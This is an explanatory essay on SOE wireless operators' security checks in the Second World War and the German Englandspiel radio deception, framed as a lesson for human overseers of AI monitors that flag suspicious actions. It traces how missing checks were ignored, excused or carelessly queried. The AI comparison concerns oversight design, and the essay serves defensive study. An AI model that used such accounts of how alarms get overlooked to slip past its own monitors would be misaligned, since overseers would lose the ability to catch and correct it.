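# Why overseers ignore alarms that were designed in: wartime agent security checks and AI monitors

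## What was a security check, and how was it supposed to warn London?

During the Second World War, the Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British body that sent agents into occupied countries for sabotage and resistance work, gave each of its wireless operators a secret mistake to make in every message. This was the operator's security check, and its only purpose was to warn London. If the mistake was missing, London was to conclude that the operator had been captured or that a German was working the radio. Captured operators repeatedly left it out, and staff in England recorded the omission, but the officers in charge kept sending weapons and people to the captured radio.

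People compare this history with the oversight of artificial intelligence because in both settings someone has to judge a distant agent from a warning that others pass on, and the warning would interrupt work that person is already doing. AI companies use AI monitors, software that watches an AI system's actions and flags suspicious ones. The monitor is often an AI model itself. As with the wartime warnings, its flags often achieve nothing until a person acts on them.

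### SOE and its wireless operators

Neville Chamberlain signed SOE's founding paper in July 1940, a few weeks after the fall of France. SOE was at its largest in the summer of 1944, with just under 10,000 men and about 3,200 women. Its headquarters occupied a group of buildings around Baker Street in London and used cover names such as the Inter-Services Research Bureau.

Each country section normally ran agents in one country. Its officers recruited the agents, briefed them and directed them after they landed. N Section dealt with the Netherlands. France needed several sections, partly because many anti-German Frenchmen and General de Gaulle would not work with each other. F Section worked independently of de Gaulle, and Maurice Buckmaster, a former manager for Ford in France, headed it from November 1941. Over the war it sent more than 400 agents into France, about a quarter of whom did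 not return.

A separate signals directorate ran SOE's radio stations, ciphers and decoding. The people best placed to notice a missing check therefore worked in a different branch from those who could call off a parachute drop.

Agents in the field worked in circuits, which usually had three London-trained members at their core: an organiser who led the circuit, a courier who carried messages, and a wireless operator who kept it in touch with England. Without the operator, a circuit could wait months for an answer from London. Colin Gubbins, who directed SOE's operations and later the whole organisation, called these operators "the most valuable link in the whole of our chain of operations".

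An agent's usual wireless set weighed thirty pounds, filled a small suitcase and needed seventy feet of aerial. A long transmission from a large town would probably bring a German detection van to the door within half an hour. Operators worked fast, often in the cold and in bad light, and they made mistakes. These made the security check less reliable, because the check itself consisted of deliberate mistakes.

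### The bluff check and the true check

Every operator had a different check. One might have to get the seventh letter of the text wrong, and another might have to replace every twelfth letter with the letter before it in the alphabet. To report "arms received", an operator with the twelfth-letter rule would change the final d to c and encode "arms receivec". A German looking on would see a spelling mistake, but a decoder in England who knew the rule would see a sign that all was well. The National Archives' *Special Operations Executive* catalogue entry describes an SOE card index with each agent's cipher details and the security measures the agent was to apply.

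A prisoner could therefore obey every German order and still raise the alarm, simply by spelling correctly.

The security check worked only while the Germans didn't know about it. They soon found out, and SOE soon learned that they had. From then on, each operator took two checks to the field: a bluff check, which he could confess if the pressure became too great, and a true check, which he was to keep secret. An interrogator who extracted the bluff check and then saw it in the next message had some reason to think he knew the whole secret, but London would receive a message with the bluff check present and the true check missing.

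A message with the bluff check but not the true one should have carried more weight as a warning than a message with neither. A hurried operator might forget both checks, and bad reception might destroy either, but an operator who repeatedly included the bluff check and left out the true one was doing what a captured agent was supposed to do. In principle, the double check therefore let London tell capture from carelessness, except when both checks were missing, which remained as ambiguous as before.

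The computer scientist Steven Bellovin thought the scheme was weak by design because prisoners could not keep the true check secret. The Germans would torture everything out of them and could test any confession against the old messages they had on file. Reinhold (2001) disagreed in *Re: Leo Marks*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, replying that most captured agents gave up everything except their checks. He based this on the memoir of Leo Marks, the cryptographer who took charge of the security of agents' codes in 1942.

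Bellovin has a point, because German interrogators learned to press for the true check, and only the toughest prisoners stayed completely silent. Some gave the check but lied about how to use it. But a check that the Germans had extracted would have appeared in the messages, so the flaw Bellovin describes cannot explain why London carried on for many months in the Netherlands when the check was absent.

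### The operator's "fist"

Another SOE safeguard was the operator's "fist", a personal style of sending Morse that shows in the rhythm, the length of the dashes and the gaps. Science News describes how British listeners early in the war learned to recognise individual German operators by their fists, even though they could not read the encrypted text. *Chatter Patterns*, a later paper from the US National Security Agency, is based on the same observation that radio operators, like other people doing a routine task, are creatures of habit.

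Before an operator left England, SOE recorded a dummy transmission on a machine that drew the operator's sending style as a graph. Staff loosely called this "fingerprinting". The receiving station could then compare later messages with the recording, or rely on experienced staff to recognise the operator by ear. Instructors encouraged trainees to rely on this method, and it did seem the better one, because a prisoner could not give away their sending rhythm under interrogation.

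A German could copy an operator's Morse keying style, however. The listeners in the Science News account were studying operators who had no reason to impersonate anyone, whereas an enemy operator with a captured set did, and could prepare. Half a dozen Germans successfully used fourteen SOE transmitters in the Netherlands to communicate with England.

A genuine operator's keying could also sound wrong. Buckmaster wrote after the war that cramp or a freezing outbuilding might radically alter a person's keying, and that his staff had at times given the benefit of the doubt to operators who turned out to be false. His reasoning is sensible enough for any single message, but if staff excused every odd message this way, the recordings would be of little use.

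### From the field to the officer's desk

A message went through encoding, transmission, reception, decoding and teleprinting before it reached the country section, and each stage could add errors.

The operator first wrote out the text, including the checks, and then encoded it. Times Higher Education's *When poetry was conscripted* explains that in the early years the operator picked words from a memorised poem as the key to a transposition cipher, which keeps the letters of a message but shuffles their order. One mistake in the shuffling could make the whole message unreadable. Marks recalls in *Between Silk and Cyanide* that agents' errors frequently left as much as 20 per cent of the traffic unreadable. When he arrived, SOE was ordering agents to encode such messages again and resend them at the next transmission, which gave detection vans more time to locate the agent.

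All this affected the checks because they were part of the text that was enciphered. Staff in England could not look for the deliberate mistake until they had dealt with the accidental ones.

The agent then transmitted the message on a set that could produce at most 20 watts, and jamming or unsteady Morse often spoiled what reached England. Gregory, in *Communicating with the European Resistance*, shows that MI6, the rival intelligence service, carried all of SOE's radio traffic until 1 June 1942, and that its head could reject messages he thought a danger to his own organisation. SOE then opened a receiving station at Grendon Underwood in Buckinghamshire, and later a larger one with forty operating positions at Poundon in Oxfordshire. Gregory suggests this late handover may be a reason to reassess SOE's part in the Dutch disaster.

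In the code room that Marks joined in 1942, whichever decoder was free took the agents' messages, regardless of experience, in between telegrams from embassies and overseas bases that used different systems. Decoders split the text into words where the sense was plain and otherwise left a jumble of letters. The country sections insisted on receiving each message exactly as it came out, because they feared that a clerk's guess would change the meaning. The decoders also knew which checks the operator should have used, and they marked on the message whether those checks were present.

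One surviving teleprint shows where that mark appeared. It came in on 12 March 1944 from the set of Harry Peulevé, an F Section agent in the Corrèze, in south-western France. The top line gives the time and date, and the line below it reads "BLUFF CHECK OMITTED TRUE CHECK OMITTED". The message then reports a run of arrests around Rouen, more than 250 miles away, and asks London to hold back an agent who might be about to leave for France. It is full of errors, such as "polife" for police, "arrestes" for arrested and "asresses" for addresses. Buckmaster or one of his senior colleagues could understand it despite the errors and act within minutes. In this case acting was right, because the news was genuine.

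The country section received two copies of each teleprint. In a busy section such as F, a signals specialist read one and a very junior officer in another room read the other. The junior pencilled in the remaining word breaks, fetched any maps or papers needed, and made sure a senior officer decided what to do if the message called for action. Juniors were soon promoted if they were good or moved elsewhere if they were not, so few stayed long enough to learn an operator's habits.

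Many people had handled the message before it reached the senior officer's desk, and he assumed they had all done their work. He read the main text, noted the source and date from the lines at the top, and ignored the rest.

The habit is easy to understand. The officer was skilled at reading past errors, and the check was an error, or the lack of one. A line about checks also stood above many good messages, so it would soon have come to look routine. F Section's staff also did not believe in the checks. Georges Bégué, the section's signals officer for the last two years of operations in France, had himself worked a transmitter there with distinction for six months without bothering with his own checks.

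Some other country sections, however, especially the small ones, examined the slightest slip and immediately suspected any operator who worded messages oddly. They were reading the same kind of teleprint, though having fewer messages to read must have helped.

No one outside the country sections made up for F Section's inattention either. From 1942 the signals directorate had a small group for signals security, but signals officers staffed it, technical questions took up most of its time, and it had little day-to-day contact with the country sections. In December 1945 SOE's security staff concluded that the organisation had needed a separate group to review all incoming traffic every day, and had realised this too late. Some of them had long been uneasy, and a February 1945 letter to SOE's director of intelligence and security complained of the "bland way" in which both the country sections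 and Signals had dismissed the checks.

It is now hard to tell how often an officer saw the line and rejected it, and how often he never saw it. The National Archives' *Records of Special Operations Executive* catalogue entry lists later weeding of the files and a 1945 fire at headquarters among the causes of lost records.

### What the check could not do

A captured agent could warn London by leaving the agreed mistake out of a message. This was a great advantage to the prisoner, since the omission took no effort and gave a guard nothing to notice. But it was also a serious weakness, because haste, forgetfulness or a poor signal could make the mistake go missing from the message London received. An agent would have been much less likely to send a special distress word by accident, but a German who learned the word could have watched for it.

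The check was also useless against an operator who willingly changed sides. He would hand over both checks and transmit in his own fist, so the recordings would not expose him either. This gap seems to have done little harm in France, where no SOE section appears to have had an operator who did this.

### Terms for alarms and responses

For both wartime radio traffic and AI systems, an overseer is the person or office that receives an alarm and has the power to act on it. For F Section's traffic, the overseers were Buckmaster and his senior staff. The decoders saw the missing check first, but they could not cancel a flight.

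A tripwire is a condition, fixed in advance, that should trigger a response when it occurs. A missing true check is a clear example. A false alarm is an alarm raised when there is no danger, such as the line at the top of Peulevé's telegram. A miss is a danger that raises no alarm, as when the Germans had extracted the true check and used it correctly.

An override is an overseer's decision to carry on despite an alarm. An officer who considered a missing check and put it down to bad training overrode the alarm, while one who never read the line made no decision at all. Either way, agents parachuted to a German reception party. The two failures need different remedies. Better evidence might change the first officer's mind, but it wouldn't help the second unless somebody made him look at it.

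An escalation rule is meant to deal with both by setting out in advance who must hear of an alarm, by when, and what stops in the meantime. SOE had a procedure for recording a missing check, but it seems to have had no rule requiring a country section to halt its drops until someone had explained the omission. Reinhold drew this lesson for computer security in 2001, when he wrote that anyone who uses a method of authentication needs a clear procedure for when it fails. His example was digitally signed e-mail, which mail systems often garble so that the signature no longer verifies. He argued that people who receive enough of these messages get used to accepting invalid signatures.

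## What did London do when the checks went missing in the Netherlands?

The Germans' longest radio game against SOE, the Englandspiel ("England game"), ran in the Netherlands from March 1942 to April 1944. N Section, SOE's Dutch country section, received its first message without the proper check within a fortnight of the first capture. It kept sending agents for another fourteen months, and the Germans were waiting for almost all of them.

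### Lauwers leaves out his check

The first captured radio belonged to Huub Lauwers, a Dutch wireless operator who parachuted into the Netherlands with the saboteur Thijs Taconis in November 1941. Their job was to form sabotage groups, and through a local contact they came to trust George Ridderhof, an informer for the Abwehr, German military intelligence. Ridderhof reported to Hermann Giskes, who ran the Abwehr's counter-espionage there. On 6 March 1942 the Germans arrested Lauwers in The Hague with three enciphered messages on him, and three days later they captured Taconis.

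According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, a chronology of the affair, SOE had told Lauwers that he could transmit for his captors if he left out his check, a wrong letter at the sixteenth place or a multiple of it. Around 12 March he sent the three messages he had been carrying. He had enciphered them before his arrest, so they contained the check, and London could not tell that anything was wrong. On 19 March he sent the first message Giskes had composed and left the check out. He had told the Germans that his check was to write "stip" or "step" for "stop", so they would still see a deliberate mistake.

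MI6 staff, who still received SOE's radio traffic, noticed that the check was missing and told SOE. Lauwers had got the check right in all seventeen messages he sent before his capture, but Charles Blizard, the head of N Section, blamed the omission on poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference. Any of these might explain one bad message, but they are less convincing for an operator with a perfect record. Blizard seems to have had some doubt, since he postponed sending the next agent, though he let a supply drop go ahead.

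The doubt did not last. *De kettingreactie in het Englandspiel* (van Rietschoten, 2011), a summary of Loe de Jong's official Dutch history, gives two reasons why N Section trusted Lauwers. It believed that the intelligence in his messages could not have come from the Germans, and that an arms drop shortly before his arrest had succeeded. Both beliefs were wrong, because Giskes was supplying the intelligence and Ridderhof had been in the field when the arms landed.

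On the night of 27 March, eight days after the first omitted check, an agent named Nol Baatsen parachuted in near Steenwijk. Ridderhof gave him the right password and led him to two Dutch policemen who worked for the Germans. Baatsen's interrogators told him that London had betrayed him, and the shock made him talk. They told later arrivals the same lie, adding details from the men they had already questioned to make it more convincing each time.

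After Baatsen's arrest, Lauwers refused to transmit until Giskes promised that the Germans would not execute captured agents. Blizard's postponement was only a half-measure, but together with a disappointing supply drop, it suggested to Lauwers that London had understood his warning and was now deceiving the Germans.

After the war Lauwers said he had also spelled out the word "caught", sending "cau" in place of the standard signal for "no more messages" and "ght" in place of the code for a change of frequency. He said he later sent the whole word and pretended it was a slip. De Jong thought London could easily have missed this. The operators who took down the Morse did not decode it, the decoders probably paid no attention to procedure signals, and the copy that went to the country section left out the meaningless letters around the text.

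The story of "caught" rests on Lauwers's word, because the British burned SOE's telegrams after the war. The evidence for the omitted checks is better, since Richard Dobson, a later head of N Section, confirmed in August 1945 that telegrams had arrived without them.

### Each captured radio brings in the next

In late March and April 1942 SOE sent more agents without telling Lauwers, and at first the Germans could not find them. London gave them a lead on 27 April, when it sent an order over Lauwers's radio for Taconis, who was in a cell, to contact another agent through a cigar shop in Haarlem. A Dutch policeman went instead. Within twelve days the Germans had arrested six more SOE agents, including the operator Han Jordaan, whose radio became the second in the game. Jordaan also held back his check, but gave it to Giskes after London asked for it.

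From May, London announced new arrivals over the captured radios and relied on "reception committees", which the Germans supplied, to mark the landing places with lights. The first two agents to arrive this way, on 29 May, brought a third radio. London then asked for a local recruit to work a fourth and parachuted a set for him, and a German police operator posed as the recruit. By the end of June the Germans were running six radios.

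The agents who landed on 26 June also brought an uncoded copy of the Plan for Holland, SOE's scheme for a secret army of 1,070 saboteurs in seventeen districts that would rise when the Allies invaded. Giskes now knew what progress London hoped to hear about, and he sent London reports of that progress.

Gerard van Hemert landed in July and refused to give up his check. Someone in London noted on his telegrams that the check was missing, but N Section carried on. *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents* (Lashmar and Staerck, 1998), an article on newly released SOE files, reports that SOE's post-mortem found that people had raised serious doubts about the Dutch network that month and that the section's chief had ignored those doubts. The post-mortem criticised a "failure when suspicion had once been aroused to test suspicions".

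N Section investigated missing checks, but it treated each case separately and did not track them over time. The British Foreign Office conceded in 1949 that several technical signs had meant little on their own but together should have revealed the truth.

The number of captured radios rose and then fell. TracesOfWar counts twelve in October 1942, and van Rietschoten a thirteenth in November. Lashmar and Staerck give eighteen channels by April 1943, and only ten were left at the end. The familiar count of fourteen transmitters, with about six German operators, falls within this range. London never knew how many Germans were operating the radios, so the number of operators can only have come from the German side, probably from Giskes himself.

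Giskes also had to fake results for London. In August 1942 London ordered Taconis's group to attack a radio station at Kootwijk that the German navy used to communicate with its submarines. German troops fired blanks there for a few minutes, the Dutch newspapers reported a failed raid, and London told Lauwers that Taconis had won a British decoration. When London asked for a leader to return and report, the Germans announced his death or arrest. They claimed that George Jambroes, the intended head of the secret army, had died in a gunfight in November 1942 and that his successor had died the following June.

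### MI6 cuts off its own captured operators

A few weeks before Lauwers's arrest, the Germans had captured Willem van der Reyden, a wireless operator for MI6. He had similar instructions about what to do if caught. He gave up his code and transmitted for the Germans but left out his check, and MI6 broke off contact.

TracesOfWar and van Rietschoten agree on this, and van Rietschoten adds that Euan Rabagliati, who ran MI6's Dutch section, cut the link at once. The two accounts aren't fully independent, since both draw on De Jong. They are also inconsistent about when van der Reyden was captured. A list of agents gives 13 March 1942, but the police arrested him on the same evening as a colleague, which points to 13 February.

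MI6 did the same thing repeatedly, which is better corroboration. The Germans had already failed to deceive MI6 using the radio of Hans Zomer, an operator they arrested in August 1941. They failed again with other MI6 radios in May 1942. In October 1942 they captured Peter Niermeyer and sent a first message from his set without the security check, and MI6 broke contact.

So another British service, working in the same country against the same opponents, used the same kind of signal and acted on it. Its reception can't have been much better either, at least in the spring of 1942, when MI6 was receiving both services' messages.

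Part of the difference may lie in the kidnapping of two MI6 men in November 1939 at Venlo, on the Dutch border, by Germans posing as anti-Hitler officers. *Het Englandspiel en de geheime diensten in Londen* (Becker and Becker, 2024) cites the journalist Max Hastings's view that MI6's leaders had an exaggerated respect for the Germans ever afterwards. In this case, that respect helped MI6. The Germans still arrested almost all the agents it landed in the Netherlands between late 1941 and mid-1942, but because MI6 cut contact, they could not use those agents' radios to request more.

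### Marks tests the Dutch traffic

Leo Marks, SOE's head of agents' codes, came to suspect the Dutch network for a different reason. His job included breaking messages that agents' coding errors had made unreadable, and in late 1942 he noticed he was getting almost none from the Netherlands. Englandspiel.eu's *Secret services*, which summarises his memoir, mentions a single agent whose messages regularly had to be broken this way. Marks could not believe that only the Dutch agents had the time and calm to encode without errors, whereas German cryptographers working at desks would have had both.

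He took the question to Seymour Bingham, Blizard's deputy and later his successor, who assured him all was well. In January 1943 he set out his suspicions in a report to his superiors. He advised them not to discuss it with N Section, which might have radioed the agents to ask why they were leaving out their checks. After Jordaan this was sensible, but it kept his best argument from the officers who were sending agents. In March Colin Gubbins, then one of SOE's most senior officers, questioned him about the report and asked who else knew of it. His superiors told him to keep quiet, and the drops continued.

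Marks also describes two tests. In one, he sent a deliberately garbled message that an ordinary agent could not have deciphered. A free agent should have asked London to repeat it, but the reply showed that someone had deciphered it, as a trained cryptographer might have done. In the other, on 19 July 1943, a signals officer ended a transmission with "HH", for "Heil Hitler", as German operators did among themselves. The man at the other end immediately sent the same letters back. The test was clever because it relied on habit and gave him no time to think.

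The "HH" reply came too late to save anyone sent under the Plan for Holland, because the last of those agents had jumped on the night of 21 May. The January report could have saved the seventeen people who, by TracesOfWar's dates, parachuted to German receptions between mid-February and the end of May 1943. One was Trix Terwindt, sent by another service, MI9, to set up an escape route for Allied airmen.

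The evidence for Marks's observation, his report and both tests is the memoir he published in 1998, fifty-five years later, in which he is the one who sees clearly. The claim about coding errors is the easiest to believe, since he dealt with such errors every day. The tests are harder to reconcile with the complaint in SOE's own post-mortem that nobody had tested the suspicions. Perhaps its writers never heard about Marks's tests.

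### The air force and a message from prison

People outside N Section finally stopped the flights. The Royal Air Force (RAF) was losing more than 10 per cent of the aircraft it sent to the Netherlands on these missions, where 1 to 3 per cent was normal. TracesOfWar puts the total losses at twelve aircraft and 83 men, while Lashmar and Staerck give eleven aircraft. Crews had noticed that they often flew in unopposed and came under fire on the way home. The Air Ministry raised the alarm in early June 1943, and the RAF suspended the flights.

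The high losses might have been due to the Netherlands' strong air defences or an unlucky choice of route, so they did not prove that the Germans were running the reception committees. But the RAF could see that losses were several times the normal rate, and because it controlled the aircraft, it could act without settling the cause.

Colonel Mattheus de Bruijne, who provided the Dutch agents, refused to supply any more from the end of May. He had heard of many arrests, and none of the people he had sent had come back. He never had the chance to act on a missing check, because the British gave him only summaries of the telegrams, which did not mention the checks. N Section was still confident, and a memo of May 1943 described a completed sabotage organisation of five groups, with 62 cells and some 420 men.

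On 23 June MI6 received a telegram from a prisoner, passed on by the Dutch resistance, reporting that eight parachutists, including the agent Pieter Dourlein, had been under arrest for weeks. MI6 told the Dutch services, who told SOE. SOE investigated, but Becker and Becker find that it mainly questioned the source's reliability. The telegram was cryptic, and a follow-up added only that it came "from Haaren", where the Germans were holding the agents in a former seminary. The name meant little to De Bruijne.

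In September Bingham finally tried a method that did not depend on the captured radios. Without telling the Dutch network, he had an agent parachute into northern France and make his own way to the Netherlands to look around. The agent spent some weeks there but failed to form a clear picture. Before his mission could settle anything, two more agents parachuted in early October with orders to contact a resistance man called Van Vliet, who was in fact Ridderhof.

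### Dourlein and Ubbink come back

On the night of 29 August 1943, Dourlein and another captured agent, Ben Ubbink, squeezed through the windows above their cell doors at Haaren and climbed down a rope made from their bed straps. Giskes used one of the captured radios to tell London that the Gestapo had caught and turned the two men, and that they were on their way to England as German spies.

They reached Bern in November, and the Dutch military attaché there telegraphed London with their story that the whole organisation was in German hands. De Bruijne believed it, but his British colleague did not. SOE investigated again, this time with MI5 and MI6, and established that something was badly wrong.

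Yet when Dourlein and Ubbink arrived in London on 1 February 1944, SOE had them arrested on suspicion of treason. Ubbink contradicted himself on some details, which made his questioners more suspicious. The British held the two men in Brixton prison from 23 May and released them in mid-June. Gubbins later apologised.

London had some reason to lock them up for a time. The Germans might have turned the two agents and sent them with a true story about a network that was already finished, because a true story would best win London's trust. But the accusation against them had come over the same radios they were warning about. An overseer who accepted that their story might be true could no longer treat Giskes's telegram as evidence against them.

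By then the Germans had noticed that London's messages were becoming meaningless. On 1 April 1944 Giskes ended the deception by sending a plain-language message on all the remaining channels. He addressed it to Blizard (cover name Blunt) and Bingham, and complained that they were trying to do business in the Netherlands without him after their "long and successful co-operation". He promised future visitors the same welcome as before. Giskes reportedly wanted to add that the prisoners were still alive, but his superiors forbade it. This claim seems to come from Giskes himself, and it flatters him.

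### How many people died

The usual count is 54 captured agents and 50 dead. In Hansard (1953), the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, agreed it was substantially correct that the Germans had captured 54 agents and executed 47 of them at the Mauthausen concentration camp. The 47 probably includes seven men from outside the Dutch operation, since TracesOfWar describes a group of 47 prisoners at Mauthausen in September 1944, of whom seven were British commandos.

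Other counts are a little lower. Becker and Becker count 51 captured SOE agents. The files that Lashmar and Staerck read listed 56 agents sent by October 1943, of whom eight survived, so 48 died. Some of the variation comes from whether a list includes MI6's agents, or Terwindt, who lived. Any of these counts supports saying that about fifty agents were captured and nearly all of them died.

Most of the agents died at Mauthausen over two days. Some died under loads of stone in the quarry, and the rest were shot. Jordaan died there in May 1945, while Lauwers survived another camp. The Germans also used the game to infiltrate Dutch resistance groups, so the losses went well beyond the agents. De Jong put the total at 130 dead and more than 200 imprisoned.

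### Incompetence or deliberate sacrifice?

Since the late 1940s, some Dutch writers have argued that no secret service could have been this stupid, and that someone in London must have known.

M. R. D. Foot, the historian of SOE who had full access to its surviving papers on the Netherlands, instead blamed good German police work and incompetence in London, among the Dutch as well as the British. Judd (2002), in *Mission not accomplished*, a review of Foot's book, lists the failings: agents unsuited to secret work, instructors who knew little about Dutch conditions, and senior officers whose attention was on other countries. Judd adds the wish to believe anything but the worst. The Germans had the same weakness, and never found out that the British had caught every spy sent to Britain and were running some of them as double agents.

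Van Der Mandele, an economist writing in *Intelligence and National Security*, suggests that psychologists would call this tunnel vision rather than stupidity. He also points out that other sections besides N Section failed to heed signs of captured radios. The conspiracy theory of a special Dutch plot would not explain why they made the same mistake.

A Dutch parliamentary inquiry reached a similar conclusion in July 1950. The inquiry, chaired by Leendert Donker, had heard more than 200 Dutch witnesses on the secret services and found serious mistakes but no treason. It had less evidence from the British side. Donker met British officers in London in October 1949, but the Foreign Office chose whom to invite, had an official in the room and told the officers they could withhold whatever they liked. Becker and Becker doubt that he left with a better understanding of what had gone wrong in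 London.

In their private correspondence, Foreign Office officials did not know the answer either. In June 1949 they wrote that SOE had discounted the checks because messages arrived garbled, agents forgot their instructions, and experience elsewhere had taught SOE not to treat a missing check as decisive. They added that people who run secret operations have a psychological resistance to believing that the enemy holds their agent. One official, Ivo Mallet, listed four possible explanations for the whole affair, including treason and deliberate sacrifice, and found it least unlikely that SOE had been stupid, lazy or careless.

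*Dossier Nordpol* (2003), a University of Amsterdam doctoral thesis by the jurist Jo Wolters, makes the most careful case that Britain deliberately sacrificed the agents. Wolters argued that MI6 and the committee that ran Britain's double agents learned of Lauwers's capture and decided to exploit it. On this theory, they hid the capture from N Section and let it keep sending agents, so that the Germans would hold troops in the west and expect an invasion near Calais. This would explain why MI6 could spot its own captured operators while SOE could not, and Britain did run deceptions of this kind. MI6's denials cannot settle the matter, because MI6 would be the guilty party.

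But Wolters produced no document showing such a decision, and Becker and Becker conclude that the thesis rests on unproven assumptions. The timing is also wrong, because the Allies did not choose an invasion site until 1943, when the game was already a year old. There is no sign that the Germans strengthened their garrison because of the game. The RAF would also have been sacrificing its own crews.

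MI6's conduct fits the deception theory worst. In March 1942 it told SOE that Lauwers's check was missing, and in June 1943 it passed on news of the eight arrests. If MI6 wanted N Section to stay ignorant, it had no reason to send these warnings. Pieter Hans Hoets, who had argued in an earlier book that there was a deception, withdrew the claim in 2006 after talking to Foot. Lauwers, who died in 2004, always believed that London had known.

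## Why were some captured radios in France detected and others not?

The Germans also played radio games with F Section's captured sets, and F Section saw through some of them. A different German service, the SS's Sicherheitsdienst (SD, or security service), ran these games. Its wireless expert in Paris was Josef Goetz, whose first attempt, in April 1943, gained nothing. He improved, and between 7 February and 7 March 1944 F Section parachuted seventeen agents to landing grounds that the Germans controlled.

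The fullest account is M. R. D. Foot's official history, *SOE in France* (1966). Foot relied heavily on agents' personal files and post-war interrogations, since some of the crucial messages no longer exist. The main cases were these:

| Operator and circuit | Germans captured the radio | Checks in the German messages | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Bloom, PRUNUS | April 1943 | Missing | London suspicious from the start |
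| Gilbert Norman, PROSPER | June 1943 | Bluff check only, at first | London disbelieved it by 7 August |
| John Macalister, ARCHDEACON | June 1943 | Correct | Six agents parachuted to it; exposed by May 1944 |
| Marcel Rousset, BUTLER | About September 1943 | Rousset described them wrongly | Four agents parachuted to it |
| Noor Inayat Khan, PHONO | October 1943 | Germans could work them out from her notes | Seven agents parachuted to it; exposed in April 1944 |
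| Lionel Lee, BRICKLAYER | February 1944 | In the wrong places | Exposed in April 1944 |

### Bloom and the Green pub

Marcus Bloom operated a radio near Toulouse. The Germans arrested him and his organiser, Maurice Pertschuk, in mid-April 1943. Goetz hurried from Paris to operate the captured set, but neither prisoner helped him.

According to *Lieutenant Marcus Bloom* (Sugarman, 2004), a biographical article based partly on SOE's files, Goetz did not know Bloom's security check. London then sent a message asking Bloom to meet his colleagues at "the Green pub". This was the Manchester Arms in Baker Street, where SOE staff drank. Goetz's puzzled replies showed that someone else was operating Bloom's radio.

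Sugarman writes that the British knew at once that the Germans had captured Bloom, but also cites a long correspondence in the files before London reached that conclusion. Both could be true. According to Foot, London saw immediately that something was wrong with the messages, then filled several bulky files arguing about what it was. Goetz got nothing out of London in the meantime, and after a month the traffic stopped. F Section's uncertainty did little harm here because the section did not treat the messages as genuine while it was deciding.

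During the dispute, an SOE officer complained that Bloom had gone to France without a "slip in" phrase, an ordinary sentence with a secret meaning. For example, an agent might ask London to tell his parents he was well to report that he was not.

### London's reply to Norman

Gilbert Norman was a wireless operator for PROSPER, a large circuit around Paris led by Francis Suttill. The Germans arrested Norman in late June 1943 and seized his radio and codes. Within days, several sources had reported the arrest to Baker Street. On 29 June, after a gap, his set came back on the air. The receiving station called the transmission "unusual, hesitant" and thought it could easily be the work of a flustered man sending under protest.

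A message from the set, apparently this one, contained Norman's bluff check but not his true one. London therefore had reports of his arrest, an odd transmission and the combination of checks that was supposed to distinguish capture from carelessness. Someone in London replied by pointing out the omission. Time's *GREAT BRITAIN*, a magazine report on early books about the affair, gives the wording as "You forgot your double security check. Be more careful."

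London's reply did more damage than silence would have. The Germans learned from it that there was a second check, that their prisoner had withheld it, and that London still believed the sender was free.

The Germans thus learned from the reply that the true check was missing. Once they had extracted it, they could put it in every later message, and the decoders in England would mark it as present. Anyone in London who had worried about the first message would then have had a reason to stop worrying, because the operator seemed to have corrected his mistake after the reprimand.

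The reply also hurt Norman. Goetz swore in 1946 that it finally pushed him into practical co-operation. Goetz had his own reasons to describe a dead prisoner as willing, but other captured agents also reported that Norman helped the Germans. When Marcel Rousset, the BUTLER operator, denied his identity after his arrest, Norman told the Germans who he was. But Norman probably did not send the false messages himself. A German signaller who had studied his style, or Goetz, usually sent them.

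Norman was not the only operator whom London corrected in this way. Maurice Southgate, an F Section organiser who survived Buchenwald, had met several of the captured agents in prison. In May 1945 he reported that "time after time, for different men", London had answered a missing true check with a friendly reprimand. The Germans then tortured the operator, sometimes for a week, until they got the true check, and sent another message with it. London replied, as Southgate remembered it, "Now you are a good boy, now you have remembered both of them." Southgate asked what the check had been for, if not for that situation.

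Southgate was repeating what other prisoners had told him, and he cannot have remembered every word exactly. Buckmaster wrote on the report that it was clearly the work of "an extremely tired man". Southgate was no doubt tired, but the comment did not answer what he had reported. One detail supports his claim that there were several cases. In his version, London reminded the operator that he had left England only a week before. Norman had been in France since the autumn of 1942, so that reply must have gone to someone else.

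Foot sees no reason to doubt the story about Norman but is cautious about whom to blame. The original messages have vanished, and nobody knows who wrote the reply. It went out on Buckmaster's responsibility, and he should have stopped it if he saw it, as should any of his superiors who noticed it in the file of messages that circulated at headquarters. But Foot thinks somebody in a signals section, with little idea of an agent's life, may have written it.

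If so, perhaps nobody deliberately overrode the alarm. A signals officer whose job was to make operators follow procedure could have noticed the missing check, seen it as a breach, and promptly corrected it without asking whether Norman was free.

### Antelme reads the messages

The contents of Norman's messages eventually gave the Germans away. France Antelme, an experienced F Section agent who knew the PROSPER group well, returned to London in July 1943. At first he thought Norman must be free because messages kept arriving from him, and he and Buckmaster agreed that Norman was not the type to transmit under duress. F Section then showed Antelme the messages. By 7 August he had convinced the staff that the Germans were writing them.

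Antelme noticed that the replies dwelt on trivial matters and gave no proper answer to London's important questions, such as where Suttill was. They never mentioned the secret flights that Henri Déricourt organised for F Section, or a close friend called Guerne, whom Norman had seen almost every day and who was now also in prison.

Goetz could imitate Norman's keying, but he did not know enough about Norman's life to write what Norman would have written. German detection vans had recorded many of Norman's earlier messages, and Goetz had the captured code, but the SD lacked the time and staff to decipher the messages. In London, Antelme could say what Norman would have mentioned if he were free.

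F Section took about six weeks from the arrest to reach this point, and the delay led to another arrest. In late July it sent two men to Paris to find out what had happened to PROSPER. The Germans, writing as Norman, arranged a meeting at a flat. One of the two men, the wireless operator Jack Agazarian, went and was arrested.

### ARCHDEACON had no past to get wrong

Macalister's radio gave the Germans a much better start. Macalister, a Canadian, had arrived in June 1943 with his organiser, Frank Pickersgill, to set up a new circuit called ARCHDEACON. The Germans caught both men within days, before the circuit existed. The Germans had the correct security checks, which Foot presumes Macalister had written down, so every message they sent could pass inspection in London, and the checks raised no alarm.

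The test that had exposed Norman's set did not work for Macalister's either. Macalister had sent no earlier messages, so London had no record of how he normally wrote, and no agent returning from France could name friends he should have mentioned.

The Germans then built the circuit that London expected. Joseph Placke of the SD toured the area in eastern France posing as Pickersgill and recruited genuine resisters to receive supplies. The resisters did not know that the drivers who took the weapons away were Germans in plain clothes. One F Section officer later explained that London had reason to believe in the circuit because "it did in fact exist".

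London sent ARCHDEACON fifteen large supply drops over ten months. François Michel, a sabotage instructor, followed three months after Pickersgill and disappeared, and F Section did not understand how until after the war. In early March 1944, six more agents parachuted to ARCHDEACON's reception parties. Two of them, Adolphe Rabinovitch and Roméo Sabourin, heard German voices, ran into a wood and opened fire. They killed two Germans before they were wounded and captured.

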